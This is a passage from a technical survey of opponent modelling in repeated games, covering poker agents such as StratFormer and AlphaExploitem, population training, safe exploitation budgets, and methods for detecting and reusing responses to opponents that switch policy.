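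Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds more per hand than the equilibrium policy did. (A big blind is a standard unit of stakes in poker.) Most of the gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which the advantage was 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain falls to 0.041. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium policy against four opponents, and lost the most, 0.171 a hand, against a player who called too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded. They conclude that an agent with an accurate model must also learn how to use it.

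The test also gives little evidence about unfamiliar styles, because Caen and colleagues created the new opponents in the same way as the training opponents. Both sets distort equilibrium play in one of six directions, and they differ only in the strength of the distortion and the random noise.

Lin and colleagues replace the estimate with the opponent's source code. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using the payoffs and the results of software tests. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging game, but it requires the opponent's program, which an agent in a repeated game usually doesn't have.

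### Building a population of responses

Training against many opponents raises the question of where to get them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generate them automatically with policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as random play.
2. Play all combinations of the players' policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
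3. Treat this table as a small game in which each player chooses one of its policies, and select a mixture for each player, such as an equilibrium of the small game.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other player's mixture. The other player draws one policy from its mixture at the start of each training game and keeps it until the end.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

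The mixture stays fixed during step 4, so the learner has a stationary target. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock, so the best response is paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium mixes them equally and no new policy can improve on it. If each new policy were a best response to only the latest one, the players would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

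Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use in step 3. Iterated best response uses only the latest policy, fictitious play uses an equal mixture of all earlier policies, and double oracle uses an equilibrium of the small game.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents can overfit to the partner they trained with. They trained pairs of agents in a game of laser tag, then matched agents from separate runs of the same training. On three maps, the new pairs earned 34, 63 and 72 per cent less reward than pairs that had trained together. With a faster, approximate version of PSRO, the losses were only 6, 8 and 15 per cent. In two other games, where the agents had less need to react to each other, there was almost no loss even with the original training method.

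Neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver (2016) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, does not store a collection of policies. Each agent has two networks and repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of a game, choose the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average-policy network otherwise, then play the whole game with it.
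2. Store what happened in a memory of recent play. If the best-response network was playing, also store its actions in a second memory, which keeps a sample from the whole of training.
3. Update the best-response network by Q-learning on the first memory.
4. Train the average-policy network to imitate the actions in the second memory.

The average policy changes more and more slowly, so each agent's best-response network faces a nearly stationary opponent. In Leduc poker, the average policies approached an equilibrium, while ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play remained highly exploitable. In limit Texas hold'em, the method lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to three leading programs from 2014, compared with 750 thousandths for a player that always folds.

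When Lanctot and colleagues compared the two methods in Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play ended up harder to exploit, but PSRO earned more against fixed opponents. They suggest that PSRO's policies had learned to recognise an opponent's flaws during a game and respond to them.

More recent evidence has weakened the case for using either method to find policies that are hard to exploit. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms on five games in 7,000 training runs. Neither PSRO nor neural fictitious self-play outperformed well-tuned policy-gradient methods in which the agent plays against itself, and PSRO did poorly in most of the games. They tested only the original versions and stopped each run after 10 million steps, so later variants or longer training might do better. They also did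 not measure how much the policies earn from weak opponents, where PSRO had its advantage in Leduc poker.

### AlphaExploitem: learning to adapt before the match

A network that reads the whole history can learn to infer the opponent's policy and respond to it in one step. During training, it plays a different opponent in each session and learns to use the history in whatever way raises its reward. If 30 per cent of the training opponents always cooperated and 70 per cent played tit-for-tat, the best policy the network could learn would be the earlier belief-based plan of defecting once as a test. Its activations would replace the explicit belief.

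AlphaExploitem, a poker agent that Murgoci and colleagues published in May 2026, uses one transformer to summarise each completed hand as a vector, based on the actions and any cards the agent saw. A second transformer combines these vectors into a description of the session so far. Separate layers process the cards and betting in the current hand. The network then combines these outputs to produce action probabilities and an estimate of the expected reward.

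The agent trains by a policy-gradient method against three pools of opponents:

- A league contains the strongest earlier versions of the agent. A new version replaces the lowest-rated member if its own rating is higher.
- A set of hand-written weak players covers familiar styles, such as folding nearly always or raising at almost every chance. There are eight in Leduc poker and seven in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards and one round of betting.
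- A buffer holds other past versions of the agent, including weak ones. These can read their own history of the session, so they may adapt to the agent during play.

Murgoci and colleagues compared AlphaExploitem with an agent that had no history encoder and trained only against a league. Against the weak players from training, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds a hand in Leduc poker and the comparison agent won 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. AlphaExploitem had both the history encoder and more varied training, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

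Murgoci and colleagues isolated the effect of the history by masking it after training, so that the same network played on the current hand alone. They also tested the network against opponents not used in training, twelve in Leduc poker and seven in Kuhn poker. The table shows average rewards in big blinds per hand. The bottom row gives the most that any policy could earn against each opponent, averaged across opponents.

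| | Leduc, trained | Leduc, unseen | Kuhn, trained | Kuhn, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| History masked | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Exact best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Without the history, the agent earned no more than the equilibrium policy against unseen opponents, so its whole advantage over that policy against them depended on remembering earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues consider the drop in earnings a lower bound on the value of the history, but it could also be an overestimate, for the same reason as with the blanked heatmaps in the foraging games. A version they trained on the same pools without a history encoder provides better evidence. AlphaExploitem captured a larger share of the available reward than that version did against every comparable opponent.

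The agent learned something general about weak play, but it exploited the opponents it had trained with more fully than unseen ones. Murgoci and colleagues also say that it exploits both equally well, and in Leduc poker its reward was slightly higher against unseen opponents. But those opponents were easier to exploit, and as a share of what a best response would earn, its reward fell from 72 per cent against familiar opponents to 60 per cent against unseen ones. In Kuhn poker the share fell from 94 per cent to about half.

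The weak opponents in the tests do not adapt to the agent. One unseen opponent in Kuhn poker switches between raising aggressively and always folding every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent does. A real player who keeps losing to the same bluff may start calling it. The past versions in the training buffer may have prepared AlphaExploitem for such changes, but Murgoci and colleagues did not measure how well it handles them.

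### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Preparation | Adapting to a new opponent | Opponents unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a model | A suitable form of model | As soon as the model changes, at the cost of new computation | Depends on whether the model can represent them |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | None | Dozens of rounds in tiny games, often millions in large ones | Can learn a response if they hold still and it sometimes earns reward |
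| Population training | Many training games, and for PSRO a new learning run for each policy | Only as far as its policies react to the history | Hard to exploit if training succeeds, but may miss their mistakes |
| Conditioned policy or sequence model | A varied pool and long training | During the match, without changing weights | May misidentify them or respond badly |

Training in advance gives an agent a large advantage in a short match. AlphaExploitem took 12 hours to train for Leduc poker on one graphics processor, but it can adjust to a new player within a session. A reinforcement learner starting from scratch would still be making mostly uninformed choices by then. In a long match against a stationary opponent, the reinforcement learner can do better, because it can keep improving from its rewards while a trained network may keep giving the same poor response to an unfamiliar style.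 An agent can combine the two approaches by starting with the trained response and updating its weights during play, provided that the opponent does not change faster than the agent learns.

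## How far can an agent safely act on its model?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can guarantee itself the value of the game by playing an equilibrium policy. To exploit an opponent's mistakes, it has to depart from that policy, and it may then score below that value if its model is wrong. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and believes that its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round on average if the belief is right, but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors.

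The agent can reduce the risk by playing paper with probability p and otherwise choosing uniformly at random. It then earns an average of 0.25p against the expected opponent and loses an average of p against one that always plays scissors, so its worst-case loss is four times its expected gain, whatever p is. This worst-case loss, measured from the value of the game, is the policy's exploitability.

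It can get better terms by choosing which action to give up. Scissors is its worst action against this opponent, while rock protects it if the opponent switches to scissors. An agent that moves weight from scissors to paper and leaves rock alone gains twice as much for the same risk:

| Rock / paper / scissors | Gain against the expected opponent | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
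| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (p = 1/3) | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling defined the ε-safe best response as the policy that earns the most against the model among those with exploitability of at most ε. The third row is one example. Their method for computing it was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

### Restricted Nash response

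Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to compute such policies in large games. They modify the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability c and otherwise plays freely, and the agent can't see which case applies. The agent's policy in an equilibrium of this modified game is its restricted Nash response. This is an ordinary equilibrium policy when c = 0 and a best response to the model when c = 1.

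In a zero-sum game, the free opponent does the agent as much harm as it can. The agent therefore maximises

c × (gain against the model) − (1 − c) × (worst-case loss)

Every restricted Nash response with c above zero is an ε-safe best response, because any policy that gained more against the model without a greater worst-case loss would have a higher score.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, moving weight from scissors to paper gains 0.5 for each unit of risk, so it is worthwhile only if 0.5c exceeds 1 − c, which requires c > 2/3. An agent with c = 0.6 should ignore its model and play uniformly. When c is between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted response is the third row of the table, and above 8/9 it is to play paper every time.

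Johanson and colleagues tested the method in limit Texas hold'em. They observed seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, and modelled each one by the frequencies of its actions. Against each model they computed a best response and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand, the unit used for all results here. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost to all six other programs and to a near-equilibrium policy, by as much as 701. The restricted response won 582 from A60, compared with 93 for the near-equilibrium policy, and lost at most 45 to any other opponent.

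The restricted response also did better when the model was slightly wrong. Two of the programs came from the same equilibrium solver and differed only in how long it had run. Against the first program, the near-equilibrium policy won 70 and a best response to the second program won 75, so using the nearly correct model this way gained almost nothing. A restricted response to the second program won 105 against the first, close to the 111 won by the restricted response to the correct model.

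In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) consider it too cautious to prepare for an opponent whose every departure from the model is a best response to the agent. They would rather protect the agent against policies close to the model, and they show that small errors in the model do limited damage. If none of the three probabilities in the example is wrong by more than 0.05, always playing paper still earns at least 0.10. This bound is much weaker in poker, because it sums the errors over every complete deterministic policy the opponent could follow.

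### Trusting the model only where there are data

With a single value of c, the agent trusts every part of its model equally. But in poker, it may have seen the opponent's first decision thousands of times and never seen some of its later decisions. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested the effect of this using models that assumed the opponent would call wherever data were missing. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising c made the restricted response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Even a million games of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because too many situations never came up.

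Their data-biased response sets a separate probability for each decision point. If the agent has seen the opponent act there n times, the opponent in the modified game must follow the model with a probability such as

c(n) = c_max × n / (s + n)

and is otherwise free. With no observations the opponent is completely free, so the agent prepares for the worst. With s = 1 and c_max = 1, nine observations give a probability of 0.9.

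In Bayesian terms, the constant s is the maximum number of imaginary observations that the agent's initial belief about each decision is worth. If the agent has no grounds for choosing what those observations should be, it can prepare for the least favourable choice of them. Johanson and Bowling prove that the data-biased response with c_max = 1 does best in the next game under that choice.

They compared this formula with three simpler rules. Under the first, the agent's trust in the model reaches its maximum, c_max, after a single observation, and the responses still overfitted. The other two require ten observations for full trust, and one of them allows partial trust before that. Both rules, like the formula, avoided overfitting even at c_max = 1. The rule with partial trust also worked with any amount of data, although with 100 or 1,000 observed games it improved only slightly on equilibrium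 play.

In these tests, every observed game revealed both players' cards, but a poker player who folds normally doesn't show them. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that when the cards stay hidden, the agent can't simply count actions at each decision point, because it doesn't know which decision point the opponent was at. The paper finds that existing methods therefore fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small games.

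### Checking the finished policy

An agent can measure the exploitability of each policy before playing it, so that its safety doesn't depend on the model. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, do this in games small enough for an exact calculation. Their agent groups similar situations and records how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when its confidence interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows, computes restricted responses for several values of c, and calculates how much a perfect opponent would win against each. It plays a response only if this amount is within a fixed budget.

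A wrong model can make the agent choose an unprofitable policy, but the expected loss per hand stays within the budget even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it. In Leduc poker, the agent's policies had an exploitability of 0.15 chips a hand, while a simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response, built from the same model with the same weight, had an exploitability of 2.04. The second and third rows of the rock-paper-scissors table show the same effect on a smaller scale. Against one opponent with many small faults, a restricted response with c = 0.5 obtained 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability.

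Across 24 opponents in Leduc poker, Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as a rival method that waits for proof that exploitation is profitable. The rival is a weak baseline, because it never began to exploit any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and scattered. Li and Huang's agent also needs time to confirm mistakes, and in short matches of a larger version of Leduc poker, it often confirmed too few to act on.

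### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit on the loss per round still allows the total loss to grow for as long as the game lasts. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the total. Their agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero, and in each round plays the best response to its model among the policies with an exploitability of at most k. Afterwards it updates the budget:

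k ← k + u(σ, o) − v

Here v is the value of the game and u(σ, o) is the average payoff of the agent's mixed policy σ against the action o the opponent took. Using the average keeps the agent from counting its own lucky draws as winnings.

The budget never becomes negative, because the agent never risks more than the budget holds. The budget also equals the agent's expected total so far minus the value of the game, v, for each round played. So over T rounds the agent earns at least T × v in expectation against any opponent, including one that knows the method. A poker hand reveals only some of the opponent's decisions, so the agent assumes that the rest were perfect. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, use a version of this rule that requires the opponent to show its cards after each hand.

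The budget can grow only if the opponent makes a kind of mistake that Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. An opponent's policy is a gift if the agent has at least one equilibrium policy to which it is not a best response. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the agent's only equilibrium policy is to play uniformly, and every opponent policy earns zero against it and is therefore a best response. The budget stays at zero and the agent always plays uniformly, even against an opponent that has played rock a thousand times in a row.

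Gifts become possible if the opponent can also pass, which gives the agent half a point. After one pass, the agent has a budget of 0.5. It can then play paper three quarters of the time and rock otherwise, which earns 0.19 against the opponent it expects. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent loses 0.5 on average and its budget returns to zero.

McCracken and Bowling had avoided the problem by adding a small allowance to the budget in every round, such as β/t in round t. The total allowance grows without limit, but the average per round goes to zero. The agent is therefore safe only in the long run, which Jeary and Turrini regard as the method's main theoretical drawback.

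An agent could also start exploiting its opponent with a single small budget. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the agent suspects that its opponent favours rock. If the opponent always plays rock, the budget triples in each of the first four rounds, and from round six the agent can play nothing but paper. Its expected total loss is never more than 0.01. But if the opponent plays rock only half the time, the agent loses its whole budget the first time the opponent plays paper or scissors in those rounds. An agent that risked a quarter of its budget each round would do better against this opponent, because its budget would typically grow by about 6 per cent a round and reach 1 after about 80 rounds.

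### When the agent has only an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Programs for these games solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game, and the translated policy is exploitable. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with v′, the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the agent starts from. The same argument guarantees the agent at least T × v′, so trying to exploit the opponent never lowers the agent's worst-case payoff below that of its starting policy.

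They tested the method on Kuhn poker with six cards, in matches of 1,000 hands. The agent's payoffs against an opponent that plays at random were:

| Starting policy | v′ | Without exploitation | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the full game | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Solved on a three-card version | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 |

The worse starting policy earned more profit because its lower v′ let the agent count more of the opponent's play as gifts and take larger risks. The lower v′ also weakened the agent's guarantee.

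### What StratFormer's safety figure measures

StratFormer, the poker network that Caen and colleagues published in April 2026, has no such guarantee. In the blend of best response and equilibrium play that it learns to copy, the weight λ on equilibrium play depends on how exploitable the training opponent is:

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − exploitability / 0.40)

The 12 test opponents had exploitabilities of 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds a hand. Against an opponent at 0.15, the blend is 22 per cent equilibrium play, and at 0.40 or above it is a pure best response. The formula therefore accounts for how much the agent could win but not for how certain it is about its opponent. The best response to a very weak player may also be very exploitable.

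Caen and colleagues say StratFormer stays close to equilibrium safety because, against an equilibrium player, it earned only 0.05 big blinds a hand less than the equilibrium policy did on the same cards. That gap is a lower bound on its exploitability, which they did not measure. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always plays rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player but loses every round to one that always plays paper. In a game as small as Leduc poker, one could measure exploitability by freezing the network after a given session and computing the best response to it.

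The average gain of 0.106 therefore has no comparable measure of risk alongside it. The equilibrium part of the training seemed to help. A version that skipped the separate modelling phase and copied only best responses gained about as much, 0.102, but lost twice as much to the equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues tested that version only once, over 1,500 hands. Li and Huang observe that learned agents of this kind, including AlphaExploitem, are vulnerable to errors in their models.

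### Opponents that play badly on purpose

An opponent can also mislead the agent deliberately. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts very cautiously, then turns aggressive when the agent is likely to begin exploiting that caution. The same can happen in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the agent plays uniformly at random for 100 rounds to collect data, then plays the best response to the frequencies it has seen. During those 100 rounds, the opponent plays rock 50 times and paper and scissors 25 times each, which loses nothing on average against uniform play. Then it switches to scissors. The agent plays paper and loses 13 rounds in a row before the updated frequencies make a different action the best response.

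More data can increase the risk from a deceptive opponent. A data-biased response relies more heavily on the model with every misleading observation, so its protection against a patient deceiver comes from keeping c_max below 1. A restricted response and Li and Huang's budget both limit the loss in each round, but a budget of 0.15 chips per hand still permits an expected loss of 150 chips over 1,000 hands.

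Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule withstands deception best, because the agent never risks more than the opponent has already lost to it. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can set bait without losing anything, the agent ignores the bait. Jeary and Turrini tested an opponent that plays at random for 100 hands and then switches to a best response for the remaining 900. With the starting policy solved on the full game, the agent averaged −0.035 a hand with exploitation and −0.041 without it. Its gains from exploiting the opponent in the first 100 hands exceeded any later losses from doing so. A more skilled deceiver would give away less than a random player does.

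Other definitions of safety protect against less. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of policies which very probably includes the opponent's true one. For example, if every policy in the set plays rock more often than scissors, the agent can safely play paper. If the opponent changes its policy after the agent has built the set, the new policy may not be in it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard called adaptation safety, which, like Jeary and Turrini's work, takes into account that an agent's ordinary policy may already be exploitable because of limited computation.

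### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply to the agent is also the most harmful one, and every equilibrium policy guarantees the agent the same value. Neither is always true in other games. In one version of the battle of the sexes, a player earns 2 if both choose its favourite option, 1 if both choose the other option, and 0 if they choose differently. Always choosing its favourite is an equilibrium policy for each player, but if both do so, both earn 0. The agent could have guaranteed itself an expected payoff of 2/3 by choosing its favourite a third of the time.

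The agent could set v to the highest payoff it can guarantee itself and apply the same budget rule, but that payoff may be the wrong thing to protect. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection would then count as perfectly safe, even against grim trigger. The worst case is also less plausible than in a zero-sum game, because an opponent may have to hurt itself to hurt the agent.

Damer and Gini treat self-interested opponents and harmful ones separately. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, searches for a policy that does well against both the predicted opponent and one that best-responds to the agent, while limiting the worst-case loss. The agent sets one parameter for its confidence in the prediction and another for the risk it will accept. The method chooses a policy for a single play of the stage game, so it does not account for later retaliation.

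## What can an agent do when the opponent changes its policy?

An agent whose opponent has changed policy can carry on as before, give old observations less weight, switch to another model or try to predict the next change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the methods into five groups, in order of how much they assume about the opponent:

| Approach | What the agent does | Opponent it suits |
|---|---|---|
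| Ignore | Averages over all past rounds | Never changes policy |
| Forget | Gives recent rounds more weight | Drifts, or switches at unknown times |
| Respond to expected types | Chooses among prepared responses | Behaves in one of a few known ways |
| Learn models | Notices a change and learns a new model | Switches rarely and then stays put |
| Reason about the opponent's reasoning | Predicts the opponent from what it believes about the agent | Changes in order to outwit the agent |

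Methods further down the table can react faster, but only if their more detailed assumptions are right.

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 90 per cent of the time for 100 rounds and 30 per cent of the time from then on. The agent wins a point when the coins match and loses one when they don't, so it should switch from heads to tails as soon as the opponent changes. If it instead plays whichever side the opponent has shown more often over all past rounds, it will switch much later. It has seen about 90 heads after the first 100 rounds and about 90 + 0.3n after n more, which is more than half of the total until n reaches 200. Over those 200 rounds it loses an average of 0.4 points a round when it could have won 0.4, so it finishes them about 160 points behind an agent that switched at once.

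### Forgetting old rounds

An agent that counts only the last 20 rounds will favour tails about 14 rounds after the change, and the delay lowers its total payoff by about 11. But a short window makes the estimate noisier. While the opponent shows heads 30 per cent of the time, the 20-round window gives the wrong reply in about 3 per cent of rounds. If the opponent showed heads 45 per cent of the time, the window would be wrong in about a third of rounds, compared with 8 per cent for a 200-round window. These errors matter less than their frequency might suggest, because a wrong reply loses little on average when the opponent shows heads close to half the time.

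The agent can also discount old rounds gradually, for instance by multiplying every count by 0.95 before adding the latest observation. In the example, this agent switches to tails after about 22 rounds. A 39-round window gives an equally steady estimate but would take about 26 rounds to switch.

Forgetting is harder when the agent sees only its own rewards, because it learns nothing about actions it doesn't take. Garivier and Moulines addressed this case in 2011 by adapting a method called UCB, which adds a bonus to each action's average reward and gives larger bonuses to actions the agent has tried less often. If the agent counts only recent trials, the bonus for a neglected action grows as its old trials drop out of the count, and eventually the agent tries it again.

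This renewed exploration is necessary. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present a theorem about agents that choose repeatedly between two actions with random rewards. Suppose an agent loses a total of R to exploration over T rounds when the average rewards never change. If T is large enough and R is small compared with T, the agent loses at least T/(22R) on some problem where the average rewards change at most twice. An agent that explores less when the rewards are stable can therefore lose more when the worse action becomes the better one.

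The best window length depends on how often the opponent changes its policy, which the agent usually doesn't know. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that restarts its learner with different settings so that its guarantee adapts to an unknown number of changes.

### Learning faster when losing

An agent can change how far it adjusts its policy after each round instead of how much it remembers. Bowling and Veloso proposed the "win or learn fast" (WoLF) principle in 2002 for two players who are both learning gradually. Each player shifts its action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff, taking smaller steps when it is winning than when it is losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the other's current play than its equilibrium policy would.

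In matching pennies, suppose the agent starts by tossing a fair coin while its opponent shows heads 90 per cent of the time. The agent shifts towards heads, so the opponent shifts towards tails, and the agent follows. If both take equal, very small steps, their probabilities circle around one half for ever, and the opponent keeps returning to 90 per cent heads. Now suppose both use WoLF, taking steps four times as large when losing as when winning. Each quarter of the cycle halves the distance from one half. After one full turn, the opponent's probability of heads peaks at 52.5 per cent.

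This makes both learners converge, but to an equilibrium, where the agent earns zero. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that convergence is guaranteed only if both players use the method. The first version also required the agent to know an equilibrium in advance. A second version, WoLF-PHC, avoids this by comparing the current policy with the agent's own average policy. A later method, the weighted policy learner, varies its learning rate continuously and requires only the agent's own rewards. Another, COLF, is designed to promote cooperation by learning slowly while rewards are changing and quickly when they are stable.

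### Detecting a change from prediction errors

If the opponent switches rarely, the agent can use all its data until there is evidence of a switch, then start again. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, do this with an algorithm called DriftER. The agent learns a model of the opponent and tracks how often the model mispredicts the opponent's actions. If the error rate keeps rising, the agent discards the model and learns another. DriftER provably detects switches with high probability, but the opponent has to keep its new policy long enough for the agent to learn it.

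An agent that already has a model of every policy the opponent might use can skip the relearning. Everett and Roberts's switching agent model of 2018 keeps a running total of prediction errors and infers a switch when the total passes a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, extended this idea to opponents that randomise. After each action, their agent does the following:

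1. For each policy on its list, it adds an error of 1 − p to that policy's total, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action.
2. It subtracts an allowance, set slightly above the average error the policy would produce by chance.
3. It keeps each total between zero and the threshold.
4. If the total for the policy it currently assumes reaches the threshold, it switches to the policy with the lowest total and halves that total.

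In the matching-pennies example, a policy that shows heads 90 per cent of the time produces an average error of 0.18 by chance, and a typical allowance would be 0.21. After the opponent changes to 30 per cent heads, the average error rises to 0.66, so the total grows by about 0.45 a round. With a threshold of 5, the agent detects the change after 11 or 12 rounds. A smaller allowance would detect it sooner but raise more false alarms.

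The rule can miss a change that makes the opponent more predictable. If the agent assumes 60 per cent heads and the opponent starts showing only heads, the error is 0.4 in every round. This is below the average of 0.48 expected under the assumed policy, so the total never grows. Missing the change does no harm in matching pennies, where the best reply is still heads, but in another game the best replies to the two policies could differ.

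Mridul and colleagues tested the method with two predators that had to catch two prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent's partner switched between chasing one prey and chasing the other every 100 steps. The agent had a trained response to each choice and averaged a reward of 90 per episode. An agent trained by a standard policy-gradient method against the switching partner averaged 60, with much more variation. But this second agent saw only the current state of the grid, not its partner's earlier moves. The result supports keeping track of the partner, but it doesn't show that this rule does so better than others. More recently, *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether agents can detect controlled shifts while they are still training, before they decide how to adapt.

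An agent can detect a policy change from prediction errors only if the change affects what it observes. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has learned to defect against an opponent that always defects, and the opponent switches to tit-for-tat. Since the agent keeps defecting, so does the opponent. Every prediction is still correct, and the agent continues to earn 1 a round when it could earn 3. Testing cooperation once every 50 rounds would lower the agent's average payoff by 0.02 a round and let it discover the change within about 50 rounds. R-max#, an algorithm that Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) introduced, makes such tests systematically by treating any situation it has not visited recently as unknown and potentially rewarding.

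A model that predicts an opponent better before it changes its policy can lead to worse play afterwards. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Epistemic Social Learning* by constructing a case with two possible opponent types and two models. One model predicts the opponent's actions better under the agent's current policy, but the other leads to better play once the opponent changes, so an agent that chooses its model only by past accuracy would choose the one that leads to worse play.

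### Recognising an opponent that returns

Players often go back to something they have done before, so an agent that relearns everything after each switch wastes effort. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) introduced a method for choosing quickly among stored policies when an agent faces an unknown task. In games, each task is a policy the opponent might be using. Before the match, the agent learns a response to each of these policies and records what rewards every response earns against every policy. During the match, it repeats three steps:

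1. Choose the response most likely to improve on the best result it currently expects.
2. Play a game with that response.
3. Update the probability of each opponent policy by Bayes' rule, according to how likely the reward was under that policy.

Suppose a response wins 90 per cent of games against one policy and 40 per cent against another, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. If it plays this response and loses, the probability of the second policy rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. The agent doesn't need to see any of the opponent's actions. In an extension called BPR+, the agent also treats persistently poor results as a sign that the opponent is using a policy not on the list, and it then learns and stores a new response.

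The method works well against opponents that switch at random, but much less well against an opponent that uses it too. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, tested several agents in a simple soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid. The opponent chose from six hand-written policies, all of which the agents' libraries covered. One of the agents was DRON, the network from 2016 that learns a vector for its opponent. Another, Bayes-ToMoP, was their own method. The table shows the percentage of games each agent won:

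| Opponent | Policy reuse | DRON | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at random | 99.4 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Uses policy reuse itself | 49.8 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 99.8 |
| Alternates between the two | 66.3 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 98.5 |

When both players use policy reuse, neither has an advantage, so each wins about half the games. Bayes-ToMoP adds a belief about what the opponent believes, which it uses to predict the opponent's next policy and prepare a response. If its win rate falls too low, it relies less on this prediction and more on its ordinary belief about the opponent. It therefore performs well against both the random switcher and the reasoning opponent. Two copies of Bayes-ToMoP again have no advantage over each other, so an agent would have to reason at least one level further to beat an opponent that uses the method.

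These results from 2018 depend on complete libraries and on learning from the result of each whole game. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the final reward with evidence from every step. For each known task, the agent learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. During the game, it updates its belief about which task it faces according to how well each task's predictions fit. This also helps the agent distinguish opponents that lead to the same final score in different ways. The agent can add a new task without retraining the models of the old ones.

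An agent's belief can be slow to change after a long stable period. In the matching-pennies example, suppose the agent knows that its opponent shows heads either 90 or 30 per cent of the time. After the first 100 rounds, the odds overwhelmingly favour 90 per cent. If the opponent then switches to 30 per cent, the agent would need about 78 rounds to favour tails. It would need only about 5 if it never let the probability of either rate fall below 1 per cent.

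Shukla and colleagues use such a lower limit in a method that also updates the behaviour types themselves. Each agent keeps a separate belief about each opponent, but all of them share one set of types. The method updates beliefs after every observation and types more slowly, after each batch of observations from many opponents. In twelve games with three actions per player, it lost less after opponents switched than the other online methods tested, including a Bayesian filter that allowed for switches but kept its types fixed. Shukla and colleagues did not compare it with agents that had trained extensively beforehand.

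### Training to adapt quickly

An agent can also prepare for changes without listing the policies its opponent might use. In meta-learning, it practises adapting to many opponents and learns how to do so with little data. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known approach, MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It searches for starting parameters θ that work well after one or a few updates. With one update, it maximises the average over training opponents i of

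Jᵢ(θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ))

where Jᵢ is the expected payoff against opponent i and α is the size of the update.

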